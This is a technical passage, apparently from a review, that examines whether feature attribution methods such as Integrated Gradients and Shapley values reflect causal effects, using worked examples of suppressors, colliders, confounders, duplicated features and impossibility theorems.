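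Tests of this kind can find plain mistakes, such as the discrepancy Lee and colleagues discovered in how a popular software library implements an attribution method. But they only check whether an attribution matches what the model computes. A hand-built network that computes 2·x2 would be one of the weighted sums used in these tests, and IG's answer of (0, 2) would pass perfectly whether the inputs came from graph A, graph B or the reversed chain in which Y causes X2.

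| What the evaluator designs | What counts as correct | What a low score may mean | IG's scores of (0, 2) in graph A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | The features that determine the label | The method is wrong, or the model uses other features | Depends on whether X1 counts as relevant |
| Data and network | The features that the network uses | The method is wrong for this network | Correct |
| SCM, compared with direct effects | The effect of each variable with the others held fixed | The method or the trained model is wrong, or the model differs from the world | Correct |
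| SCM, compared with total effects | The effect of each variable through all paths | The same, or the method leaves out indirect effects | X1 is too low by 1.6 |

### Two causes and a noise variable

Sengupta and colleagues include two tests on SCMs in a paper that is mainly about whether explanations are stable. In the linear test, X1 and X2 cause Y, and X3 is noise. Next to several stability scores, they report a column called "Mass":

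| Method | Mass |
|---|---|
| IG | 0.87 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.83 |
| SHAP | 0.61 |
| Mutual information | 0.29 |
| HSIC | 0.26 |
| Permutation importance | 0.18 |
| Random scores | 0.04 |

Sengupta and colleagues write that IG and DeepLIFT correctly attribute importance to the causal variables and that mutual information and HSIC are "causally uninformative". The numbers seem to support this, but the paper never defines Mass, and it is hard to find a definition that fits all the numbers.

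The reported figure for random scores, 0.04, is too low to be the share of the total absolute score that goes to X1 and X2, which is how Zhang and colleagues define precision. If the three scores come from the same distribution, each feature receives a third of the total on average, so X1 and X2 together should get about 0.67.

Mass may be a share rescaled so that chance counts as 0 and perfection as 1. IG's 0.87 would then correspond to a share of about 96%, and the figure for random scores would make sense, but the figure for permutation importance would not. Suppose that Y = X1 + X2 + noise, that the features are independent with variance 1, and that imperfect training has produced the weights (1, 1, 0.1). At the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, IG gives (1, 1, 0.1), so 95% of the total goes to the causes. Permutation importance is twice the square of each weight, or (2, 2, 0.02),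 so more than 99% goes to the causes, because squaring shrinks small weights relative to large ones. Under any measure based on shares, permutation importance should therefore do at least as well as IG here, but in the table it is barely above the random scores.

Mass might also be a plain sum of scores. The rows would then not be comparable, because IG measures changes in the prediction, permutation importance measures squared error, and mutual information has its own units.

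The low figures for mutual information and HSIC are just as puzzling. If X3 is independent of everything else, both measures are zero for X3 and positive for the two causes. In the example with exact weights of (1, 1, 0) and Gaussian features, X1 and X2 each have about 0.35 nats of mutual information with the model's output. Estimates from a small sample could obscure this difference, since they can be positive even for an irrelevant feature. The measures would also fail to separate causes from noise if X3 had no effect on Y but was correlated with X1 or X2. Mutual information would then be positive for X3, while IG would be zero as long as the model did not use X3. Correlated features would make the test much more interesting, but the paper does not state whether they are correlated. It is also unclear which version of mutual information the table refers to, because Sengupta and colleagues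 describe the scores in one place as estimates around each input and in another as constant across inputs.

The differences among the top three methods also need explaining. For a linear model, all three give nearly the same scores if the average of SHAP's background data is close to the baseline of the other two. Sengupta and colleagues compute SHAP with 100 background samples in their main benchmark. For a feature with variance 1, the average of those samples would typically be within about 0.1 of the true mean, which seems too small a difference to explain a drop from 0.87 to 0.61. The trained model may have been a nonlinear network, even though the SCM was linear, or the methods may have had different settings.

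Even a clearly defined share would miss the kind of error that occurs in graph A. If we add an independent noise variable X3, the best model is still 2·x2, and IG at (1, 1, 1) gives (0, 2, 0). The share is 100% because all of the score goes to X2, a cause of Y. Yet X1, which has a total effect of 1.6, scores 0, the same as the noise variable. The linear test could reveal this error only if one cause acted through the other. "X1 and X2 cause Y" allows for that, but it more naturally describes two separate causes, whose direct and total effects are the same.

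### What the rank correlations mean

The second test uses a nonlinear SCM with five variables and a two-layer network. Sengupta and colleagues report that IG and DeepLIFT recover the correct ordering, X1 ≫ X3 ≫ {X2, X4, X5}, with a Spearman correlation of 0.894 and a Kendall correlation of 0.837. Both are the highest values the test allows, even though they are below 1.

The Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks, and tied items share their average rank. Let rank 5 be the largest effect. X1 then has rank 5, X3 has rank 4, and the other three share rank 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. Attribution scores from a trained network are almost never exactly equal, so their ranks are 1 to 5 without ties. The mean rank is 3 in both lists. For a perfect attribution, the distances from the mean are:

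| | X1 | X3 | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 2 | 1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Attribution scores | 2 | 1 | 0, −1, −2 |

The products add up to 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 8. The squares add up to 8 in the first row and 10 in the second. The correlation is therefore 8/√(8 · 10) ≈ 0.894.

The Kendall correlation compares how two lists order each pair of variables. Five variables form ten pairs. Three of these are tied in the true effects, which leaves seven that an attribution can get right or wrong. Tau-b, the usual version for data with ties, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the square root of the number of untied pairs in one list times the number in the other. If the attribution has no ties and gets all seven pairs right, tau-b is 7/√(7 · 10), or 0.837.

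A single mistake would have been visible:

| Attribution scores, highest first | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| X1, X3, the other three | 0.894 | 0.837 |
| X3, X1, the other three | 0.783 | 0.598 |
| X1, one of the other three, X3, the remaining two | 0.671 | 0.598 |

A single comparison of five variables could not produce the reported values unless the true ranking had ties, because without ties the Spearman correlation would be a multiple of 0.1 and the Kendall correlation a multiple of 0.2. So the two statistics agree with each other and with the ordering that Sengupta and colleagues describe, and the ranking was perfect.

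A perfect ranking is still a modest achievement with only five variables. Six of the 120 possible orderings put X1 first and X3 second, so random scores would match the truth about once in 20 attempts. The agreement between IG and DeepLIFT adds little evidence, because both methods explain the same kind of network and often give similar scores. Repeated runs could strengthen the result. If 0.894 is an average over several training runs, every run must have produced a perfect ranking, because 0.894 is the highest possible score. If it comes from one run, or from scores that Sengupta and colleagues averaged before ranking, it counts as only one success. Their main benchmark uses ten random seeds, but they don't say how many the SCM tests used.

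The sign "≫" also suggests that the effects were far apart, which makes them easy to rank. For example, if Y = 3·X1 + X3 + noise, where the features are independent and the features and noise each have variance 1, the correlations of X1 and X3 with Y are about 0.90 and 0.30, and those of the other three features are zero. An analyst could get the perfect ranking from these correlations without training a model. Sengupta and colleagues give rank correlations only for IG and DeepLIFT, so the test does not show whether SHAP, permutation importance or plain correlation would have done worse.

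In the paper they submitted on 4 February 2026, Sengupta and colleagues also leave out several details that matter for interpreting the results. Neither the main text nor the appendices give the equations of either SCM, the dependence among the features or the sample size. They also don't explain whether the true ranking refers to direct or total effects, or how the scores for single inputs were combined into one ranking. The paper links to code that may contain some of this information.

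### The same effects in a different order

The list X1 ≫ X3 ≫ {X2, X4, X5} ranks the variables by their effect on Y, and different causal orders can produce the same ranking. In each of the following SCMs, raising X1 by one raises Y by 3 in total, and raising X3 by one raises Y by 1. The other three variables are independent noise.

| Equations | Causal order of X1 and X3 | Total effects of X1 and X3 | IG for X1 and X3, moving each from 0 to 1 |
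|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 3·X1 + X3 + noise, with X1 and X3 independent | Neither comes first | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| X3 = 0.5·X1 + noise; Y = 2.5·X1 + X3 + noise | X1 comes first | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 1 |
| X1 = ⅓·X3 + noise; Y = 3·X1 + noise | X3 comes first | 3 and 1 | 3 and 0 |

IG ranks the features perfectly in the first two SCMs and would obtain the reported correlations of 0.894 and 0.837. But the ranking alone does not show whether X1 influences X3. Reading it as a causal sequence from X1 to X3 would be right in the second SCM and wrong in the first.

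In the third SCM, such a reading would reverse the true order, and IG could not reliably recover even the effect ranking. X3 acts only through X1, so the best model ignores it, and its score is zero, like those of the three noise variables. After training on a finite sample, all four would have small scores in an arbitrary order. If each order is equally likely, X3 comes second a quarter of the time, and the average Spearman correlation with the total effects is about 0.56 instead of 0.894. IG's perfect ranking therefore suggests that X3 had a direct effect in the SCM of Sengupta and colleagues, though a single run could not rule out chance.

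## Why do attributions credit variables that are not causes?

In graph A, IG gives X1 a score of 0 even though X1 affects Y. Attributions can also give a large score to a variable that has no effect on the outcome, even with the best possible model and unlimited data.

### Suppressors and colliders

Suppose a cook weighs flour in a bowl and wants to predict the weight of the flour, Y, from the total weight, X1, and the weight of the bowl, X2. We measure each weight as a deviation from its average. Let Y and D be independent, each with variance 1. Graph C is then:

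- X2 = D, the weight of the bowl.
- X1 = Y + D, the total weight.

Suppose a scale reading X1 is the sum of the flour's weight Y and the bowl's weight X2, so the causal graph is Y → X1 ← X2. The best model for predicting Y is f = x1 − x2, which recovers Y exactly. Yet both features have a total effect of 0 on Y, because using a heavier bowl or pressing down on the scale does not change the amount of flour.

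X1 is a collider, a variable at which two arrows meet. X2 is a suppressor. It carries no information about Y by itself, but the model uses it to cancel the noise that the bowl adds to X1.

If the flour is two units heavier than average and the bowl one unit lighter, the input is (1, −1) and the prediction is 2. With Gaussian variables and a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are:

| Quantity in graph C | X1 | X2 |
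|---|---|---|
| IG, DeepLIFT, marginal Shapley values at (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley values at (1, −1) | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Permutation importance (rise in mean squared error) | 4 | 2 |
| Mutual information with Y, in nats | 0.35 | 0 |
| Direct and total effects on Y | 0 | 0 |

IG assigns half the credit to the bowl. At the input (0, −1), where the total weight equals the average, it assigns all the credit to the bowl.

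Conditional Shapley values credit the bowl because its weight helps predict the flour's weight once the total is known. Knowing only that X2 = −1 leaves the expected prediction at 0. Knowing only that X1 = 1 raises it to 0.5, since on average half of any excess weight is flour. Then learning that X2 = −1 raises it to 2, because a light bowl means the excess must be flour. X2 therefore contributes 0 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second, which averages to 0.75. Statisticians call this collider bias, in which two independent causes become dependent once we know their common effect.

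### Which methods credit the suppressor

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) defines a minimum requirement called the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature with a non-zero score is statistically associated with the target. IG lacks it, as its score for the bowl shows. The property is weaker than causal correctness, because a method can have it and still credit X1, which rises with the amount of flour but does not affect it, or sneezing in the flu example.

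Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the scores for a classification problem of this kind. The class is −1 or 1 with equal probability, X1 is the class plus noise, and X2, the suppressor, is only noise. The two noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear rule gives X2 a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ for each unit of weight on X1. In one of their illustrations, c is 0.8 and the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5, so the two weights are about equal in size. A larger s₁ would make the suppressor's relative weight larger, so discarding the low-scoring features would not reliably remove it.

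| Credit the suppressor | Give it zero |
|---|---|
| Gradient, IG, LIME | Pattern: covariance of each feature with the model's output |
| Marginal and conditional Shapley values | M-plots: expected output given one feature's value |
| Permutation importance, partial dependence plots | FIRM: standard deviation of that expected output |
| Counterfactual explanations | |

The formula that Wilming and colleagues give for IG contains squared inputs, which do not follow from IG's definition for a linear model. The correct score is the weight times the distance from the baseline, but this is also non-zero unless the suppressor equals its baseline value. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest input change that alters the decision, also credit suppressors. In graph C, the smallest change that lowers the prediction from 2 to 0 is from (1, −1) to (0, 0), and half of that change is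 to the bowl.

The three methods in the right-hand column use the distribution of the data and look at one feature at a time, so they never condition on the collider. But they can miss causes that act only in combination. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with an outcome that is the product of two independent coin flips. Their version, with flips worth 0 or 1, does not quite work, because a single 0 makes the product 0. The example works with flips worth −1 or 1, because knowing one flip leaves the expected product at 0, while knowing both determines the product. The statistical association property would then require a score of zero for both causes.

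### What it means to use a feature

IG's score for the bowl is correct as a description of the model and wrong only as a claim about the world. If we change the entry for x2 and leave x1 alone, the output changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The bowl also matters for accuracy, because without X2 the best model is 0.5·x1 and its mean squared error is 0.5 instead of 0. A developer deciding which columns to keep should therefore keep X2, even though changing the bowl would not give a cook more flour.

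Haufe and colleagues respond that "using a feature" is ambiguous. If the cook switches to a heavier bowl, both inputs rise by the same amount and the prediction stays the same, because the model uses the input x2 to cancel the bowl's effect on its output. This ambiguity matters when an auditor finds that a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The attribution score does not show whether the model uses the attribute as evidence about job performance or to remove the attribute's influence from another feature.

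They also argue that the statistical association property is necessary for diagnosing models, for scientific discovery and for choosing interventions. The argument is convincing when people want to learn about the world, except for causes that work only in combination. It goes too far for model diagnosis, because one of the needs they list is a developer's need to remove unused features, and that developer has to know that the model uses the suppressor.

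It is unclear how often this problem arises in practice. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are widespread and give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier benchmark with linear data, found that methods including SHAP and permutation importance failed to reject suppressors. But it concedes that the effect of suppressors on real explanations is hard to estimate.

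### Suppressors in images

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended these tests to nonlinear problems. They generated 12 data sets, each with 40,000 greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels. The images contain T-shaped or L-shaped figures made of four blocks, which a model must use to determine the class. In the linear task, a T at the top left or an L at the bottom right is added to the background. In a second task, the figure multiplies the background. In a third, the figures vary in position and rotation. In the fourth, called XOR, every image contains both figures, each lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

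The background is white noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the pixels beside a figure carry information about the noise underneath it. These pixels are suppressors because a model can use them to subtract that noise.

Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a simple neural network and a convolutional network, tuning the strength of the figures so that average accuracy was at least 80%. They applied 16 attribution methods and measured, among other things, the share of total absolute attribution that falls on the figures. In the tasks with fixed positions, the two figures cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels before their edges are blurred, so random scores would put roughly an eighth of the total on them.

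In most cases the methods did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise, and no method was best in every case. Networks with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different attributions. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend Pattern to neural networks, did well on the linear task but poorly when the figures moved.

Clark and colleagues changed the strength of the figures as well as the background, so fainter figures could account for part of the drop in scores. In the multiplicative task, the strength setting was 0.64 on white noise and 0.04 on smoothed noise. Only the XOR task used the same setting, 0.1, for both. The scores appear only in box plots, so it is hard to judge the size of the effect in each task.

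On smoothed backgrounds, a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that does not use the model, beat nearly all the attribution methods when the figures moved and in the XOR task. This is probably because smoothing removes sharp edges from the background but not from the figures. The filter scores well without explaining anything about a network, so the benchmark measures whether the highlighted pixels are related to the class. It counts a background pixel as an error even if the network uses it.

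The XOR task also shows the limits of judging features one at a time. Each figure is lighter than the background half the time in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. The pixels count as important only because the benchmark's definition also includes features that the designer linked to the class.

### Intervening on the other features

Collider bias comes from observing the collider, so Martin and Haufe propose intervening on it instead. In their notation, the usual Shapley value of a feature Xⱼ averages

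E[Y | Xⱼ, S] − E[Y | S]

over sets S of other features, which they call the context. With the best model, this is the same as the conditional Shapley value. Their causal context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley values, average

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

with the same weights. They still observe Xⱼ itself but set the context from outside. An intervention cuts the arrows into the variables it sets, so it cannot create a dependence between the causes of a collider.

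In graph C, do(X1 = 1) means forcing the scale to show 1. The reading then no longer depends on what is in the bowl, so knowing the bowl's weight gives no information about the flour. When X2 is added after X1, its contribution falls from 1.5 to 0, and its cc-Shapley value is 0. The value for X1 stays at 1.25 because nothing in the graph causes X2, so setting X2 to −1 has the same consequences as observing it. The scores are now (1.25, 0) and no longer sum to the prediction of 2, so the method does not satisfy completeness.

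X1 keeps its credit by design, although it has no effect on Y. Martin and Haufe considered intervening on Xⱼ as well, but rejected the idea because every feature would score zero when all of them are effects of the target. Those scores would be useless for finding features that are informative about Y, which is their goal. However, (0, 0) would be the right answer in graph C for an analyst who reads the scores as a list of causes.

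Attributions that use the causal graph can still credit the suppressor. The causal Shapley values described earlier are computed by intervening on all the features, but they explain the model's output, and in graph C they are (1.5, 0.5).

Martin and Haufe use a medical version of graph C as their main example. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test, and glucose depends on both carbohydrate intake and diabetes:

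glucose = 85 + 0.4·carbohydrates + 40·diabetes + noise

In their equations, 15% of patients have diabetes, regardless of how many carbohydrates they ate at breakfast. But among patients with a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 93% at a carbohydrate intake of 35 and under 1% at an intake of 85, because the larger breakfast explains the reading without diabetes. The usual Shapley values therefore make a high carbohydrate intake look protective, while the cc-Shapley value of carbohydrate intake is zero.

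Collider bias can also reverse the sign of a real cause's attribution. In a second simulated example, raising body mass index (BMI) from 25 to 35 increases the probability of diabetes from 12% to 27%. BMI and diabetes both raise two blood-sugar measurements. When these measurements are included as observed context, high BMI gets negative Shapley values. Its cc-Shapley values are positive, and since nothing causes BMI in this graph, they match the effect of intervening on it.

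To test whether this holds more widely, Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 linear SCMs with eight features. They compared the regression weight of X1 alone with its weight when X2 was observed and when X2 was set by intervention. Where X2 acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the weight a lot, while intervening on it left the weight unchanged. The theory predicts this, so the experiment mainly shows that the method still works when the graph has to be estimated, which they did using DirectLiNGAM on data with non-Gaussian noise.

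The cc-Shapley experiment on real data uses measurements of eight proteins to predict the level of one of them, PKA. The researchers fitted an SCM to the measurements using a published causal graph, then computed the usual Shapley values and cc-Shapley values on samples from it. Another protein, PKC, has a slightly positive association with PKA. Its usual Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. The scores for a third protein, Jnk, hardly changed. These results show that the choice of context affects the scores on realistic data, but not that cc-Shapley values are closer to the true effects, because the scores were compared with each protein's own association with PKA.

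### Hidden common causes

A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the outcome, as X2 is in graph B. IG correctly gives X1 a score of 0 there, but only because the data include X2. If X2 were missing, the best model would be f = 1.6·x1. IG would then give X1 a score of 1.6, which would be correct in graph A, even though X1 has no effect on the outcome in graph B.

The remedies for suppressors do not help here. X1 is associated with Y, so a score of 1.6 is consistent with the statistical association property. Pattern and mutual information also give X1 nonzero scores. With X1 as the only feature, its cc-Shapley value is also 1.6. Martin and Haufe assume there are no hidden common causes, which they acknowledge is usually an oversimplification.

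Including a noisy measurement of the confounder removes only part of the error. If the data contain W, which is X2 plus noise with variance 0.36, the best model is 0.8x1 + w, so IG still gives X1 a score of 0.8.

A hidden common cause can also change the sign of a real effect. If Y = 2·X2 − 0.5·X1 + noise and X2 is missing from the data, the best model is 1.1·x1. An analyst would see a positive score for a variable that lowers Y.

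Analysts sometimes need an attribution to credit a variable that is not a cause. Haufe and colleagues mention a study in which attributions helped researchers discover that an image classifier relied on a watermark. The watermark did not determine what the pictures showed, but the model would fail on pictures without it. The attribution could reveal this dependence, but someone still had to recognise the watermark as an artefact. Wilming and colleagues note that attribution methods do not distinguish a confounder from a suppressor.

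### Duplicated features

When two features carry the same information, the data may not even determine which model is best. Sengupta and colleagues give the example of recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose a temperature with variance 1 has an effect of 2 on Y, and the data contain two identical, standardised columns for it. Every model of the form

f = a·x1 + (2 − a)·x2

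then makes the same predictions. At the input (1, 1), IG gives (a, 2 − a), which could be (2, 0), (1, 1) or even (5, −3). The choice depends on details of training. A penalty on squared weights, for example, would lead to (1, 1). If the second column is a backup thermometer, changing its reading has no effect on Y, but it may get half of the credit or all of it.

Conditional Shapley values are (1, 1) for all of these models, because each column determines the other. Permutation importance can make the temperature look minor. A column that has all the weight gets an importance of 8, but if the two columns share the weight equally, each gets only 2, because shuffling one leaves the other intact.

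Nearly duplicate features cause a milder version of the problem. In graph B, the weight on X1 should be zero. With 100 rows of data and noise of variance 1 in Y, the standard error of that weight is about 0.17 when the correlation between the features is 0.8. It rises to 0.7 at a correlation of 0.99 and to 2.2 at 0.999, where a typical error is as large as the true effect of X2.

Sengupta and colleagues tested duplication by copying one axis of a motion sensor in data on human activities. They report a score for the original, a score for the copy and a measure of how consistently the method handles the duplication, where 1 is perfect:

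| Method | Original | Copy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| SHAP | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Mutual information | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| HSIC | 0.58 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Random scores | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

They conclude that IG and DeepLIFT split the credit between the two columns, while mutual information and HSIC inflate it. The table can't establish this because it omits the sensor's score before the duplication. If IG originally gave the sensor 0.82, it split the credit, but if it gave 0.42, it counted the sensor twice. The consistency measure doesn't help much either, since random scores get a perfect 1.00, and so does HSIC, despite having the largest gap between original and copy. The paper's own proof implies that an exact copy should have no gap, so the gap may reflect estimation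 error or separate noise in the two columns.

The text also cites the table as evidence that another method, the Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio (MCIR), "correctly merges the duplicate feature", but the table has no row for MCIR. This method, which Sengupta and colleagues developed in earlier work, scores a feature by the information it adds about Y beyond its most correlated neighbours:

MCIRᵢ = I(Y; Xᵢ | neighbours) / [ I(Y; Xᵢ | neighbours) + I(Y; Xᵢ and neighbours) ]

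Here I stands for mutual information. Once either the original column or its exact copy is known, the other adds no information, so both score 0. In the temperature example, MCIR would therefore give no credit to the only cause of Y. Sengupta and colleagues say that the method keeps the total importance of duplicated features stable, but under this formula the total falls to zero.

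## When does an attribution predict what an intervention will do?

In the earlier example of the duplicated temperature column, the model is f = x1 + x2 and the true effect of temperature on Y is 2. Raising one of the entries by a unit raises the model's output by 1, while heating the room by a unit raises both readings and increases Y by 2. An attribution could be used to predict either result. The first is easier to predict because it depends only on the model, but the standard scores can be wrong even for the first.

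### Removing a feature as an intervention on the input

Janzing and colleagues argue that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP by conditioning on the present features. To see what the inputs in a set T contribute, we should set them by hand, which cuts their link to the object's true features, and let the other inputs vary as they usually do. The expected output is then

E[output | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

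where X_rest follows its ordinary joint distribution. This is the value function behind marginal Shapley values. The remaining inputs keep their dependence on one another but no longer depend on X_T. The only causal knowledge the formula requires is that the inputs cause the output, which holds for any model.

Conditional values, by contrast, can be nonzero for a feature the model does not use, as they are for X1 in graph A. In another example, where f = x1 and the two features are always equal, the unused feature gets half the credit.

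Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphone motion sensors, and found smaller errors for the marginal version. This adds little to the argument because the attribution they took as correct, w(x − E[X]), where w is the feature's weight, is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The conditional version could have matched it only if the features had been independent.

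Software developers have largely followed their advice. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used tools compute marginal values by default.

### The case for conditional values

Setting inputs independently can produce combinations that never occur. In graph A, x2 = −2 is six standard deviations from the value expected when x1 = 2. The model's output for such an input depends on how it extrapolates, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this can make marginal values misleading when features are highly correlated.

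*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model" because they credit only the features the model uses, while conditional values are "true to the data" because they account for correlations among features.

Their example for marginal values is a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set the top ten to their averages one after another, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking. This had to happen for a logistic regression like theirs, because setting a feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly its marginal Shapley value, so no other ranking can lower them further. The test also covers only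 the model's behavior, since real applicants can't set their age to the average.

Chen and colleagues' example for conditional values uses gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they assigned some credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped.

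Even so, conditional values do not reliably predict what an intervention will do. In graph B, they give X1 a score of 0.8, though X1 has no effect on Y. Spreading credit among correlated genes helps when the model has dropped some true causes, but it also gives credit to correlated genes that have no effect. Chen and colleagues got similar results by computing marginal values for an Elastic Net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features. The advantage of conditional values in this test therefore came largely from a weakness of the Lasso. Training the Elastic Net took seconds, while one step of the conditional computation took six hours.

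Conditional values may be more useful for detecting proxies. Chen and colleagues found that body mass index (BMI) received credit in a mortality model that excluded it, through the features correlated with it. An auditor could look for a protected attribute in the same way, although they concede that a plain correlation analysis would also work.

Janzing and colleagues are right about interventions on the input. A conditional value describes how the expected output changes as someone learns the features' values, and learning a value is different from setting it. The objection about impossible inputs still affects which interventions are worth considering, but it doesn't change what the model would do under them.

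### Where marginal scores fail too

Janzing and colleagues justify the value assigned to each set of features. A Shapley value averages differences between many of these values, so it may not match the effect of any one intervention.

In the earlier example f = x1·x2, IG and Shapley values both give (½, ½) at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). But setting either input alone to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. Raising x1 alone from the baseline changes nothing. The score of ½ is the average of these two effects, 1 and 0. Completeness rules out the scores (1, 1) because they sum to 2, while the output differs from its baseline value by only 1.

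An attribution can also mislead when the model has only one input. Let f = 4x − x², with input 3 and baseline 0. The prediction is 12 − 9 = 3 and the baseline prediction is 0, so every method that satisfies completeness gives x a score of +3. The score correctly gives the drop in output from resetting x to 0, but it contains no information about the effect of raising x above 3. The curve peaks at x = 2, so someone who took the positive score as a reason to raise x from 3 to 3.5 would lower the output to 1.75.

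The gradient, by contrast, predicts the direction of a small change's effect but can be wrong about a reset to 0. At x = 3 the gradient is −2, which correctly implies that a small increase in x lowers the output. Using the same gradient to predict the effect of resetting x to 0 gives a rise of 6, when the output actually falls by 3.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this failure is general. They imagine a user who sees a model's scores at an input x and must choose between two hypotheses about the output near x, such as "it rises with feature j" and "it falls with feature j". "Near" means that feature j moves by at most δ and the others stay fixed. The user may apply any rule to the scores. Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity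 is the probability that it rejects the first when the second is true, both for the least favourable model. The main theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves ½ and ½, so no rule based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The attribution method satisfies completeness and a property that Bilodeau and colleagues call linearity. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature must get the score that its own function would get alone. IG and marginal Shapley values satisfy both. Conditional Shapley values lack linearity, since they give X1 a score of 0.8 for f = 2·x2, so the theorem does not cover them.
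- The baseline, or some of the background data, lies outside the neighbourhood of x.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near x with straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, while linear models do not.

A case with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Take x = 3, a baseline of 0 and δ = 1, and consider two models:

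- The first is x/2 up to x = 2 and 2x − 3 after that.
- The second is 2.5x up to x = 2 and 9 − 2x after that.

Suppose two models each take a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 3 at the input, so both get a score of +3. But as the feature increases from 2 to 4, the first model's output rises and the second's falls. The score can also change while the model's behaviour near the input stays the same. For example, changing the output at the baseline from 0 to 10 turns the score from +3 into −7. The same construction works with more features if the model ignores all but one, because completeness and linearity then assign the whole difference in output to that feature.

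Two common readings of attributions are therefore not guaranteed to hold for flexible models. A positive score does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers relied on the second reading when they took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

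Sarpong and Commey's result limits what a user can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy two reasonable requirements, though they describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of such requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves something closer to that description, that a ranking cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear.

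The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the scores mislead in practice. For the models f = a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, where a has a standard normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues state that the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time if the background average of xⁿ lies between ½ and 1. That condition is not enough, because with n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.9, the score has the wrong sign only about 1% of the time. The bound holds if the background data also have mean zero. For example, with n = 2 and a background variance of ¾, the sign is wrong 31% of the time.

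They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, with ten trained networks for each. One task was recourse, which means finding a change that would improve a decision. The user had to say whether raising or lowering a feature by up to a tenth of its range would increase the output. The other task was to identify the features that the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, all the methods were close to random guessing.

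The recourse result partly reflects the experiment's rule, which was to raise a feature if its score exceeded a threshold. For the model f = 2·x2 at x2 = −1, IG with a baseline of zero gives −2, although raising x2 raises the output. Even in a linear model, a feature below its baseline gets a score with the wrong sign. Dividing the score by the feature's value minus its baseline would give the correct slope of 2. This may also explain why IG did better when the baseline was every feature's minimum, since no feature can then be below its baseline. The theorem is unaffected because it covers every rule, including ones that divide the scores this way.

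### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can compute an attribution can usually also run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding which change matters, making it, and looking at the output. For f = 4x − x², a single run at x = 3.5 is enough to show that raising x to that value would be a mistake.

A single query shows the output at only one point. Establishing that the output stays flat over a whole range requires a limit on how steep the model can be. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of input, and we want to detect any change of 0.01 or more as a feature rises by up to 0.05. If such a change occurs anywhere in the range, the output must differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of the range. Eleven random queries would then find a difference with more than 91% probability, with no risk of a false alarm.

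The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations give a sensitivity above 90% with perfect specificity. That is feasible for many models, but the same approach would be infeasible for every pixel of a photograph. They present it as a starting point for methods with guarantees. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) instead drops completeness as overly restrictive.

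### From the model to the world

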